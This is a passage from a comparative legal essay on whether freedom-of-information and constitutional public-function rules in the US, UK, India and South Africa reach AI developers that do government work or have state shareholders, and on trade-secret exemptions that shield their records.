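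In its second *AllPay* judgment (2014), on the remedy, the court held that Cash Paymaster was an organ of state when it did this work. People depended on it for a constitutional right, so it could not stop the work while the agency found a replacement. The court also held that Cash Paymaster had no right to profit from an unlawful contract and that the public was entitled to scrutinise what it earned. If the agency did not make a new award, the company would have to file an audited statement of its income, expenses and profit, and the agency would have to get it independently checked.

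The agency neither appointed a new company nor prepared to pay the grants itself. Black Sash, a human-rights organisation, went to court weeks before the contract was due to end on 31 March 2017. The Constitutional Court extended the contract for 12 months, required regular progress reports, and ordered the company to give auditors access to its financial information. It also required safeguards against using grant recipients' personal data for marketing.

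These orders made a private company account publicly for government work, which most doctrines do not require. But they covered only the company's finances, not its files in general, and the court made them because the contract was unlawful. A developer with a valid contract could not expect similar orders. However, *AllPay* suggests that a developer that took on an essential service might have to keep providing it after the contract ended.

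South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act 2000 gives requesters a more direct route. It defines a public body in nearly the same words the Constitution uses to define an organ of state, and under it a body can be public for some purposes and private for others. If a developer's work for the state counts as a public function under legislation, people can request records of that work without giving a reason.

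If a developer does not count as a public body under South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act, people can still request its records, because the Act also covers private bodies. The requester must then show that the record is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights". The courts have read "required" to mean reasonably required, which is less than essential but more than useful. In *Unitas Hospital v Van Wyk* (2006), the Supreme Court of Appeal refused a widow access to a private hospital's report on its nursing, which she wanted before deciding whether to sue over her husband's death.

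Campaigners had more success against the steelmaker ArcelorMittal. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered the company to give the Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance its plan for dealing with pollution at its steelworks. The Alliance had relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The case matters for AI because an organisation acting in the public interest obtained a private company's internal assessment of a hazard.

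A person flagged by the imaginary developer's system could use this route to seek the records behind the decision. A campaign group seeking the developer's safety tests would have to link them to a right, such as the right to security of the person, and explain why it needed those documents. The developer could object that the tests were commercially sensitive. Even then, the Act requires disclosure if the record would reveal an imminent and serious risk to public safety and the public interest clearly outweighs the harm. The main practical difficulty is that most frontier developers keep their records abroad, where a South African court order may be hard to enforce.

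### The US Constitution

With few exceptions, private bodies such as companies have to respect US constitutional rights only when their conduct counts as "state action". Their conduct can count if they perform a public function, but the Supreme Court has defined public functions very narrowly.

In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a Pennsylvania utility cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity for non-payment. She argued that it should have given her notice and a hearing, as a state would have to. The company had a partial monopoly, and the state regulated it heavily. The state had also accepted the company's terms, which included the right to disconnect customers. The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3, holding that supplying electricity was not a power "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State" and that regulation did not make the company's decision the state's own.

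The Court applied the same rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run Manhattan's public-access cable channels. The non-profit showed a film that criticised it, then suspended the two film-makers, who sued under the First Amendment. By five votes to four, the Court held that the non-profit was not a state actor, because private bodies had also run such channels. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that very few functions qualify, such as running elections or operating a company town. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the city had rights over the channels and had appointed the non-profit to run them in the city's place.

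Safety evaluations fail this test easily. Governments began testing frontier models only in 2023, and the companies were already doing it themselves. Intelligence analysis is a better candidate, but US agencies have long used private contractors for it, so the developer could say that the work is not exclusive to the state. (The Court has a separate rule for corporations that the government creates and controls, from a 1995 case called *Lebron*.)

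Under *Halleck*, a private body may also be a state actor if the government outsources a constitutional obligation to it, as with a doctor under contract to treat prisoners. A company that searches people's messages on the government's instructions may also count as the government's agent under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. This might cover the developer's intelligence system. But the Supreme Court held in 2001 that people cannot claim constitutional damages from a private company working for the federal government, so a claimant would mainly seek an order to stop the searches.

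None of this would give the public access to the developer's records. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), two men from other states challenged Virginia's practice of limiting its records law to its own citizens. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit and stated that the Constitution gives no right to the information that FOI laws provide. If a state agency has no constitutional duty to answer requests, a company cannot acquire one by becoming a state actor.

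A person who sues a state actor can obtain documents through discovery. Criminal defendants have a stronger right, because prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence, including evidence known to others "acting on the government's behalf in the case". If the police used a developer's system to identify a suspect, prosecutors might have to give the defendant records showing that the system had also pointed to someone else, even if those records were on the developer's servers. The general public might not get access to them.

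### Public function or purchased service

How a court describes the work may decide most of these cases before it applies any legal test. A court could describe safety evaluation as software testing or as part of the state's protection of the public, and intelligence analysis as sorting text or as surveillance. The Vermont prison case and *YL* both depended on a similar choice.

The first argument that a developer performs a public function under a government contract is that the government would otherwise do the work itself. Government institutes already test models and intelligence officers already read intercepted messages, so the contract may only transfer a government task to the developer. The developer also works with material that ordinary customers could never give it, such as classified files or a rival's unreleased model. Finally, the people affected have not chosen to deal with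 the developer, and someone flagged by a surveillance system cannot opt out the way a customer can stop using a chatbot they distrust.

The developer can respond that it sells the same skills to banks and hospitals, and that the state is just another customer. Companies were testing models before governments were, and independent evaluators test them without any public powers. Officials also decide what to do with the results. US procurement rules have long barred agencies from contracting out the direction and control of intelligence operations, so a lawful contract should leave those decisions with accountable officials. A practical objection is that a company working for many governments could face different public duties in each country. It might refuse to do safety evaluations at all, which would leave the public less informed.

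The argument that officials make the decisions is strong when they can check the developer's work. It is much weaker if the system flags thousands of people and officials approve nearly all of its suggestions, or if the regulator has no staff who could repeat a test. On this view, a developer that gives a regulator one opinion among several is selling a service, but it would be performing a public function if the law required models to pass its test before release.

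Intelligence analysis is currently easier to classify as a public function than safety evaluation is. But classifying it that way would probably lead to the release of fewer documents, because access laws protect national security. More of the contents of safety evaluations could probably be published safely.

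## Companies the state owns or part-owns

A government can become a part-owner of a developer without hiring it. In June 2026 President Trump said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 5 June 2026). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. OpenAI also proposed that other American AI companies give up similar stakes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), but Reuters could not immediately verify the report. At OpenAI's March valuation, the shares would be worth roughly $42.6 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have announced a deal since.

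The administration already had a good deal of influence over OpenAI, which in late June held back the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Even if the government also owned 5 per cent of the company, US law would almost certainly not require OpenAI to answer the public's requests for information. The government already owns a larger share of Intel, the chipmaker, and Intel has no such duty.

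### The government's shares in Intel

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion in subsidies that the company had already been awarded under federal chip programmes, and took 433.3 million shares in return. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the terms. About 159 million of the shares stay in escrow until Intel receives its payments under Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips. Commerce must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters, such as proposals that would damage the company's relationship with the government. It can buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent.

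In its press release, Intel called the 9.9 per cent stake passive, "with no Board representation or other governance or information rights". Commerce therefore has no special right to Intel's files as a shareholder. The deal also treats most of Intel's obligations under its earlier grant agreement as discharged. If those obligations included progress reports, as grant conditions usually do, Commerce may now receive fewer documents than it did before it became a shareholder.

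The public has learned more about the deal from a lawsuit than from the government's shareholding. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Richard Paisner, an Intel investor, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in Delaware on 5 March 2026. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) sues on behalf of Intel, which shareholders may do when they think the directors have wronged the company. Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported in April that Paisner calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure and that Commerce had moved the case from state to federal court.

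Internal notes and board minutes from the case became readable in November. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) describes a call in which a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, accepted that Intel's board could refuse the offer but warned that refusal "will have consequences". The directors approved the terms even though they found them unattractive. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act, the law that created the grants, allows the arrangement.

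Anyone could have asked Commerce for Shapiro's own notes under US FOIA, though the exemption for internal deliberations might have covered them. The Act did not apply to Intel, so no one could have used it to get the board's minutes from the company.

The government's influence also goes beyond the formal terms. Before Intel announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, its chief executive called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The published terms gave Commerce no right to approve a share sale. A requester will find no record of such a call unless someone at Commerce made a note of it.

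### Government-controlled corporations in US law

Since 1974, the definition of an agency in US FOIA has included any "Government corporation" and any "Government controlled corporation". The wording, reproduced in Access Reports' *FOIA Commentary* (2000), doesn't specify an ownership percentage. A House committee wanted the definition to cover bodies that "perform governmental functions and control information of interest to the public", according to the court in *Irwin Memorial Blood Bank v. American National Red Cross* (OpenJurist). The committee described a government corporation as a wholly government-owned corporation that Congress set up by statute, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, which produces electricity. Its examples of a government-controlled corporation included Amtrak, the passenger railway.

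In *James Rocap v. Victor H. Indiek and Federal Home Loan Mortgage Corporation* (1976), the D.C. Circuit held that Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from lenders, was a government-controlled corporation under the Freedom of Information Act. Freddie Mac had argued that it was no more government-controlled than an ordinary national bank. Its shares carried no votes, and 12 regional home loan banks held all of them. The court disagreed because a federal statute had created Freddie Mac, its three directors were the members of a federal regulatory board, and the government closely supervised and audited its business. Government control was therefore enough, even though the Treasury owned no shares.

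Courts have rarely found that much control since then. In *Irwin*, a San Francisco blood bank wanted records from the American Red Cross, which Congress had chartered. The President appointed eight of its 50 governors, and the Defense Department audited its accounts. The Ninth Circuit held in 1981 that the Red Cross was not an agency, because the government did not direct its operations. The judges looked for something like the day-to-day supervision that the Supreme Court had required in *Forsham* a year earlier.

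In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. HEW*, a consumer organisation asked for the records of a doctors' group in Washington that reviewed the care of Medicare patients. The federal health department paid for all of the group's work, and a trial judge ruled that the group was an agency. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 1981 because the doctors reached their own conclusions without the department's daily supervision. When Congress replaced these groups in 1982, it wrote into the statute that their successors were not agencies under US FOIA.

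The Smithsonian Institution, which runs the national museums, is even closer to the government. In *Dong v. Smithsonian Institution* (1997), an employee sued under the Privacy Act, which uses US FOIA's definition of an agency. The D.C. Circuit held that the Smithsonian was not an agency, because the government did not control it in the way the definition requires and it was not an executive-branch establishment either. Congress appoints nine of its 17 regents by joint resolution, and six of the others are members of Congress, so the President does not run it. The Smithsonian answers requests anyway, under its own policy. Several other bodies on the edge of government do the same, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP, 2008). A developer with a state shareholder could adopt such a policy, but nobody could sue it under US FOIA for ignoring a request.

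Conrail is a better guide to a government stake in an AI company than the Red Cross, the doctors' group or the Smithsonian, which had no shares for the government to buy. Congress set up this freight railway in the 1970s from the remains of bankrupt lines, and the government owned 85 per cent of its common stock until it sold the company in 1987. FOIA Wiki's *Entities Subject to FOIA* lists Conrail among the bodies outside the Act. But Congress had declared in Conrail's founding statute that it was not an agency, and an AI developer would have no such clause if the government simply bought shares in it.

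The Treasury also owned about 61 per cent of General Motors after the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009, and a larger share of the insurer AIG. Neither company began to answer US FOIA requests, and journalists who wanted to know about the bailouts wrote to the Treasury. This is weak evidence about the law, because no court seems to have ruled on whether either company had become an agency, but it suggests that the government does not think owning most of a company's shares makes it one.

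### Amtrak, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Supreme Court's test for whether a company is part of the government is a constitutional one. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), Amtrak had refused to display an artist's political advertisement in Penn Station, New York. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not part of the government. The Court held 8–1 that Amtrak was part of the government for free speech purposes, because the government had created it by special law to serve public goals and had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

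Twenty years later, in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), freight railways objected that Congress had let Amtrak, which they considered a private company, help write performance standards for trains. The Court again treated Amtrak as governmental, noting that the President chose most of its board, the government controlled its stock, and Congress set many of its goals.

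Amtrak must answer information requests because Congress applied US FOIA to it in a separate provision, but only for years in which it receives a federal subsidy. Neither ruling imposes this duty. In *Lebron*, the Court accepted that Congress's disclaimer settles whether ordinary statutes covering government bodies apply to Amtrak.

A private developer would probably fail the *Lebron* test as well. The government did not create OpenAI or Anthropic by special law, and buying shares in them later is not the same as creating them. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders filed a bill that would put 50 per cent of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Even under this bill, the largest current proposal, the result would be arguable, because a fund with exactly half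 the votes could block any shareholder resolution but could not choose a board by itself.

The government gained almost complete power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, when their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, became their conservator. The Treasury bought preferred shares in each company and received warrants for 79.9 per cent of the common stock. By then, Freddie Mac was no longer the same kind of body as in *Rocap*, because Congress had reorganised it in 1989 and let private shareholders elect most of its directors.

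*Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, the 2011 ruling that kept the companies' files closed, did not decide whether the companies had become agencies. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group, had asked the regulator for records of the companies' political donations and argued only that the regulator now controlled those records.

A freedom-of-information request sent to Fannie Mae itself would probably also have failed. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), a case about constitutional rights, the D.C. Circuit held that the company had not become part of the government, because the government's control under a conservatorship is not permanent. If the US government took charge of a failing AI developer in an emergency, the developer's files would probably stay closed for the same reason, except for those that officials used.

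### Britain's rule on wholly owned companies

Ownership brings a company under UK FOIA only if public bodies own all of it. Under section 6, a company counts as publicly owned if its only members are ministers, government departments, other listed public authorities, companies that these bodies wholly own, and people acting for them. Parliament amended the section in 2012 because the original version left out companies that councils owned jointly.

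One private shareholder is therefore enough to keep a company outside the Act. After the 2008 financial crisis the government owned more than 80 per cent of the Royal Bank of Scotland, but UK FOIA never covered the bank. NATS, which runs air traffic control, is also outside the Act, although the government owns 49 per cent of it and holds a special share with extra powers. Ministers can also exempt a wholly owned company by order, as they did with the bank Northern Rock when they nationalised it in 2008.

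The rule is easy to apply, since officials only need to check the register of shareholders, but it is also easy to avoid. If the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up a company to run a national AI supercomputer and gave a developer 1 per cent of the shares, the company would have no general duty to answer requests. A joint venture between the British and French governments would also fall outside the rule, because a foreign state is not a British public authority. The government's Sovereign AI programme invests in private companies, so its stakes are unlikely to bring any of them under the Act.

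Requesters could still use the "on behalf of" rule to get the department's usage records, if the supercomputer company kept them under a contract.

### Ownership, control and finance in India

India's Right to Information Act 2005 is much broader. It gives citizens access to the records of any body "owned, controlled or substantially financed" by the government. Any one of the three is enough, and the Act sets no threshold for them.

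The leading case is *Thalappalam Service Co-operative Bank v State of Kerala* (2013). The state official who registers co-operative societies had told all of them to answer information requests. The societies objected that their members owned them. The Supreme Court of India agreed, holding that government control must be substantial and that merely supervising or regulating a body is not enough. Subsidies, grants and tax exemptions do not count as substantial finance unless the body practically runs on them and "would struggle to exist" without them. The person requesting the information has to prove that the control or finance is substantial.

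Six years later, the Court ruled more favourably for requesters in *DAV College Trust and Management Society v Director of Public Instructions* (2019). It held that private colleges were public authorities because the state paid a large part of their costs. It said that financing could be "substantial" without covering more than half of an institution's costs, and that free or heavily discounted city land could itself qualify.

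The two rulings are hard to reconcile fully. A college that got 40 per cent of its income from the state might survive without that money, which would count against coverage under *Thalappalam* but perhaps not under *DAV*. The difference matters for AI because India's government offers developers subsidised computing time. A start-up that could not have trained its model without the subsidy has a fair chance of being a public authority under either ruling. An established company that used the subsidy to save money would have a good argument against coverage under *Thalappalam* and a weaker one under *DAV*.

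Among the Indian cases, those about airports most resemble an AI joint venture, because the companies involved mix private investors with state shareholders. Kerala's government owns about a third of the company that runs Cochin airport. The state's Chief Minister chairs the board, and other ministers sit on it. Kerala's information commission decided in 2019 that the company was a public authority, and the Kerala High Court agreed in 2022 and again on appeal in 2025. India's Central Information Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2011 about the company running Mumbai's airport. The state-owned airports authority held 26 per cent of that company and had provided the land.

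These rulings suggest that a minority stake can be enough when ministers run the board or the state supplies something essential, but not that a third of the shares is enough by itself. A fund that held a third of an AI laboratory and left its founders in charge would be a very different shareholder from Kerala's government.

*Thalappalam* also helped requesters in one respect. The Indian Act defines information to include material about a private body that a public authority "can access" under another law, and the Court said the registrar must supply whatever the law entitles him to get from the societies. The US rule in *Forsham* is the opposite: an agency's right of access has no effect unless the agency uses it. If an Indian statute let a ministry demand safety tests from AI developers, citizens could ask the ministry for those tests even if it had never collected them. A contractual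 right would probably not have the same effect, since the definition refers to access under a law.

### State control in South Africa

South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act defines a public body by its public functions under legislation, without mentioning share ownership. The courts have nevertheless relied on state control in deciding some cases.

In South Africa, records that a company made under state control can remain open to access requests after it is privatised. Mondli Hlatshwayo, a master's student, requested the minutes of meetings that the steelmaker Iscor had held in the 1960s and early 1970s. The state had founded Iscor under a 1928 statute, but had since privatised it, and it had become part of the Mittal group. In *Mittal Steel South Africa Ltd v Hlatshwayo* (2006), the company argued that it was a private body, but the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered it to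 give him access. Steelmaking is not obviously a government function, so the court asked instead whether the state had controlled Iscor when the company made the records. The court found that it had, so the minutes were records of a public body.

In South Africa, people can still request a company's records from a period of state control after the state gives up that control. If the state held most of an AI company for five years and sold its stake in the sixth, a researcher could ask for the board minutes from those five years. Under US FOIA the same request would probably fail, because no agency would control the minutes by then.

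In *Transnet Ltd v SA Metal Machinery Co* (2005), nobody disputed that Transnet, the state's transport company, was a public body. Transnet had rejected SA Metal's bid to remove waste from ships at Cape Town, and SA Metal asked to see the winner's prices. Transnet gave it the documents with the prices blacked out, and the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered it to disclose the prices. The law reaches much further when it covers the company itself, as SA Metal could request commercial documents without having to prove that any ministry held a copy.

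These cases are difficult to apply to AI because Iscor operated under its own statute and Transnet took over the railways and harbours under one. A company that the state formed under ordinary company law to train a language model might be able to argue that it performs no function under legislation, however many shares the state holds. A court could respond that *Mittal* made control the test, but the point is unsettled.

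### Five stakes in four countries

The table below applies these rules to an imaginary AI company, registered under ordinary company law, in which the state owns between 5 and 100 per cent of the shares. The state votes its shares like any other investor and has no special powers, and the company gets no other public money. Each cell shows whether the company itself would probably have to respond to requests, with a question mark where the answer is doubtful.

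| State's share | United States | United Kingdom | India | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No: the government lacks control | No: private shareholders remain | No: the state neither owns, controls nor substantially finances it | Not as a public body: the state lacks control |
| 10% | No: Intel is in this position | No: private shareholders remain | Probably not (?): a very large investment might count as substantial finance | Not as a public body: the state lacks control |
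| 49% | Probably not (?): private owners can outvote the government if they act together | No: NATS is in this position | Probably (?): Cochin airport fell under the Act with a smaller state share, but ministers sat on its board | Unclear (?): it depends on who picks the directors in practice |
| 51% | Probably not (?): the government could elect the board, but General Motors never answered as an agency | No: private shareholders remain | Yes: the state has the final say over the company | Probably (?): the state controls it, but no statute governs its work |
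| 100% | Probably (?): it looks like a "Government corporation", but the House committee had statutory bodies in mind | Yes: section 6 covers it | Yes: the state owns it | Probably (?): it resembles Transnet, but without a founding statute |

In the United States, it is least clear whether FOIA applies at high levels of state ownership. This may matter less than it seems, because the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 forbids agencies to set up or acquire a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress specifically authorises it. Congress would therefore probably have to legislate before the government took over a developer completely, and could then decide whether FOIA applied.

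A "no" in the South African column is less final than in the others, because the Act has a separate route to private bodies' records, whoever owns the shares.

### Board seats, golden shares and funds

A state's influence over a company, and the information it receives from it, depend on more than the size of its stake. A state that negotiates ordinary information rights will receive accounts, forecasts and perhaps reports on safety incidents. Once a ministry holds these documents, people can request them like any others in its files, subject to the exemptions. If officials never use their information rights, the public gains little, even in Britain, because a company there usually keeps its accounts for its own purposes and not on behalf of its investors.

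A board seat gives the state much better information, but that information may be harder for the public to obtain. If an official joins a developer's board and receives its papers by email, a British ministry could rely on *Farfan* to argue that it holds the papers only for the official in the separate role of director, because directors owe their duties to the company. It could not rely on that argument if the official was there to report back or if colleagues used the papers for ministry work. An American agency could argue that it did not control papers its official held as a director, but the argument would weaken each time the official passed them to colleagues. If the state appoints an outsider, such as a retired executive, the papers may never enter a government system.

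If the state chooses most of a company's directors, that can affect whether the company is covered. This was part of the Supreme Court's test in *Lebron*, and control of this kind also counts in India and South Africa.

A golden share is a single share, or special class of shares, that lets the state veto certain decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the government can veto the closure of production sites and some other business decisions, and it is unclear whether officials will seek a similar arrangement with AI companies.

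A golden share that lets the government veto specific decisions probably wouldn't make a developer an agency, because a veto is not day-to-day supervision. In Britain it makes no difference to section 6. But a golden share could produce more useful records than the US government's shareholding in Intel does. To get consent, the company has to tell the government what it plans and usually why, and the government has to reach a decision. If the US government held a veto over, say, the release of new OpenAI models, each application would become an agency record when it arrived, and the official reply would be one too. OpenAI would have good reason to mark every application as a trade secret and to settle as much as possible by phone before applying.

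The government might not hold OpenAI shares directly. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the company sees the plan as a way to give the public a share of the gains from AI, perhaps through a public wealth fund. If Congress created the fund as a government corporation, US FOIA would probably cover it. People could request records of how it valued its shares, how it voted and what OpenAI's managers had told it. OpenAI itself would be no more likely to count as an agency, and the usual exemptions could apply to its letters to the fund.

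Holding shares through a fund makes little difference to the law in Britain, because section 6 of UK FOIA treats shares held by a company that ministers wholly own as if ministers held them directly. If such a fund bought every share in a developer, UK FOIA would cover both the fund and the developer, but if it bought 99 per cent, UK FOIA would cover only the fund.

Axios also mentions the possibility of putting the shares into Trump accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Families would then own the shares, and the state might have no stake in OpenAI. The Treasury would have records of how it ran the scheme, but no more reason than before to hold information about the company's models.

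## Exemptions for trade secrets, research agreements and national security

When a government withholds a developer's document that it has in its own files, the likeliest grounds are business secrecy and national security.

Exemption 4 of the US FOIA protects trade secrets, as well as "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from a person (including a company) and that is "privileged or confidential". Courts use two definitions of a trade secret, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. A model's weights would probably meet either. Most disputes concern commercial or financial information, which includes contracts, prices and test reports.

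### When information is confidential

When a company had been required to submit information, most federal courts from 1974 until 2019 let an agency withhold it only if release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit adopted an easier test for information that companies gave voluntarily, under which the agency only had to show that the company did not customarily publish it.

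The Supreme Court abandoned the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received through the food stamp programme. The trial judge ordered release because the shops would not suffer substantial competitive harm, and a grocers' association appealed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption* explains that an agency may now withhold a company's records if the company keeps them secret and the agency has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the agency's promise is required.

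Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would still have required genuine harm to the company's business. He feared that officials and companies would otherwise keep information from the public merely for convenience. His worry applies to AI contracts, because a ministry and a developer can help create the exemption by adding a confidentiality clause to their agreement. The ruling probably made less difference to safety testing, because developers give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, so the easier test would already have applied.

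### Whether the agency must also show harm

Congress had meanwhile made withholding harder with the 2016 amendment, which lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not consider the amendment because the newspaper's request predated it.

Two trial courts soon disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019, a judge in San Francisco held that it protects confidentiality itself. On that view, every release of confidential information causes harm, and the amendment adds nothing. The same year, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required the government to explain how release would genuinely harm the company's economic or business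 interests. Because the government had not yet done this, the judge declined to rule in its favour on that exemption.

The Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) was the first appeals-court ruling on the question. Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted the documents behind the FDA's approval of Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. Reviewers in five FDA offices had unanimously recommended against approval because of weaknesses in the company's clinical studies, which involved 12 patients, but a senior official overrode them. The FDA released more than 45,000 pages but blacked out parts of the study reports.

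The court rejected the San Francisco approach and held that an agency must show foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, but Seife still lost. The company's chief of staff, who was neither a scientist nor a doctor, explained how competitors could use the data to design their own studies. Seife's own expert conceded that some of the information had a "small incremental value to competitors", and the court did not require the harm to be large or measurable in money. It also held that US FOIA has no exception for information that would serve public health. A developer could oppose disclosure of its safety tests in the same way, even if government testers had advised against releasing the model.

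Commentators disagree about how much *Seife* helps requesters. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, a law review essay, counts two recent appeals-court rulings as a promising way to limit the effects of *Argus Leader*. *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, from the law firm Crowell, takes the opposite view, that a company able to explain why it keeps something private has usually explained the harm already. Later results tend to support Crowell's view. In the case described in LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), a case summary from August, campaigners had requested the documents that Tyson Foods submitted to get approval for a "climate-friendly" beef label. The court let the agency withhold the accounting method behind the claim. The requirement to show harm still helps requesters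 when an agency gives no reasons, but a company with a competent witness can usually meet it.

### What makes information commercial

Requesters have had more success arguing that information is not commercial. Will Evans, a reporter at the Center for Investigative Reporting, asked the Labor Department for the annual reports in which federal contractors counted their staff by job category, sex and race. The department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that objected. Five of those companies became test cases, including the security firm Allied Universal, which argued that rivals could use the number of guards it employed to work out how many hours of guarding it could sell.

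In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ordered the release of companies' staff numbers. It held that information is commercial only if it was made to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Staff numbers were only one of several things that affected Allied Universal's sales, so the link was too indirect to make them commercial. The court did not ask whether release would harm the companies, because harm has no bearing on whether information is commercial. It left open how the 2016 amendment applies.

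The Labor Department planned to finish releasing the contractors' reports in February 2026, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). By then the data were six to ten years old, and President Trump had revoked the order that required contractors to file the reports.

The ruling would help someone who wanted an AI developer's staffing figures, but it would help little with other requests. An agency would have to show more than a remote connection to sales before it withheld, for example, the number of people a developer assigns to safety work. But the court listed many kinds of information that are commercial, including prices, customers' names, the terms of agreements and records of a product's health and safety. Safety tests of a model sold to the public fit easily into the last group.

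Whether a supplier's name is commercial is harder to say. CREW asked the Justice Department for its contracts for pentobarbital, the drug used in federal executions. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that revealing a contract's existence was not enough to make the suppliers' names commercial. In 2024 the trial judge again let the department withhold the names, along with the disputed contract terms, reasoning that the names were inseparable from the companies' business in that market. In FOIA Advisor's *FOIA Commentary (2025)*, Allan Blutstein welcomed the decision, while Ryan Mulvey objected that a name cannot be commercial "in and of itself" if it becomes so only by appearing in a contract. Mulvey's reading seems closer to what the D.C. Circuit held. CREW did not appeal, so an AI company that wanted to hide its part in an unpopular project could cite the 2024 decision.

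### Companies that sue to block release

Companies can also go to court to stop an agency from releasing their information. The leading case is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), which concerned workforce records much like the ones Evans requested. Chrysler had government contracts and had to report on its employment of women and minorities, and a defence agency planned to release documents about two Chrysler plants. The Supreme Court held that the exemptions in US FOIA allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to, so Chrysler could not rely on Exemption 4 to block the release. But it could ask a court to review the agency's decision and argue that release would break another law.

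The law that usually prohibits agencies from disclosing business information is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency generally has to withhold whatever the exemption covers. This could undermine the 2016 amendment, which requires an agency to show harm before withholding records unless another law prohibits disclosure. If the Trade Secrets Act counts as such a law, agencies would almost never have to show harm to a company. Neither the Second Circuit nor the Ninth Circuit decided the point.

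A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn companies before releasing information they have marked as confidential, so most companies never need to sue. The FDA sent the documents Seife requested to the drug company, and the two exchanged proposed redactions for weeks. The Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that did not object. An AI developer should therefore expect to be notified of a request for its contract and to propose redactions.

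Two suits by defence contractors suggest how a court might treat a similar suit by an AI developer. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. NASA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit stopped NASA from releasing the itemised prices of a satellite launch contract, because other customers could have used them to bargain for lower prices. In *United Technologies Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2010), two makers of aircraft parts tried to block the release of government inspectors' reports on their quality control. The same court sent the case back for the agency to reconsider whether the reports revealed proprietary processes, but it rejected the argument that bad publicity was itself a competitive harm. Both cases applied the old harm test, but an agency could still cite the second against a developer that fears only embarrassment from a government evaluation.

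### Two shields for partnership paperwork

Agencies do not have to show harm when they rely on Exemption 3, which covers material that another statute keeps secret. Two such statutes matter for AI partnerships.

One exemption covers the Pentagon's other transaction agreements. Congress added it in 1997, and it is now 10 U.S.C. 4021(i). Nobody can use US FOIA to compel the release of a company's proposal and supporting documents, or of business plans and technical information the company submitted in confidence, for five years after the department receives them. The protection applies even if there was no competition for the award.

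The list does not include the signed agreement. It probably also excludes reports that a developer delivers after the work begins, because the statute covers only information submitted in a process that could lead to an award. The department could reply that prototype work is such a process if it might lead to another agreement. The protection for proposals for ordinary contracts (41 U.S.C. 4702) has no time limit, but it no longer covers any part of a proposal that the parties put into the contract. The five-year protection has no such exception, so a developer could argue that an annex copied from its proposal remains protected.

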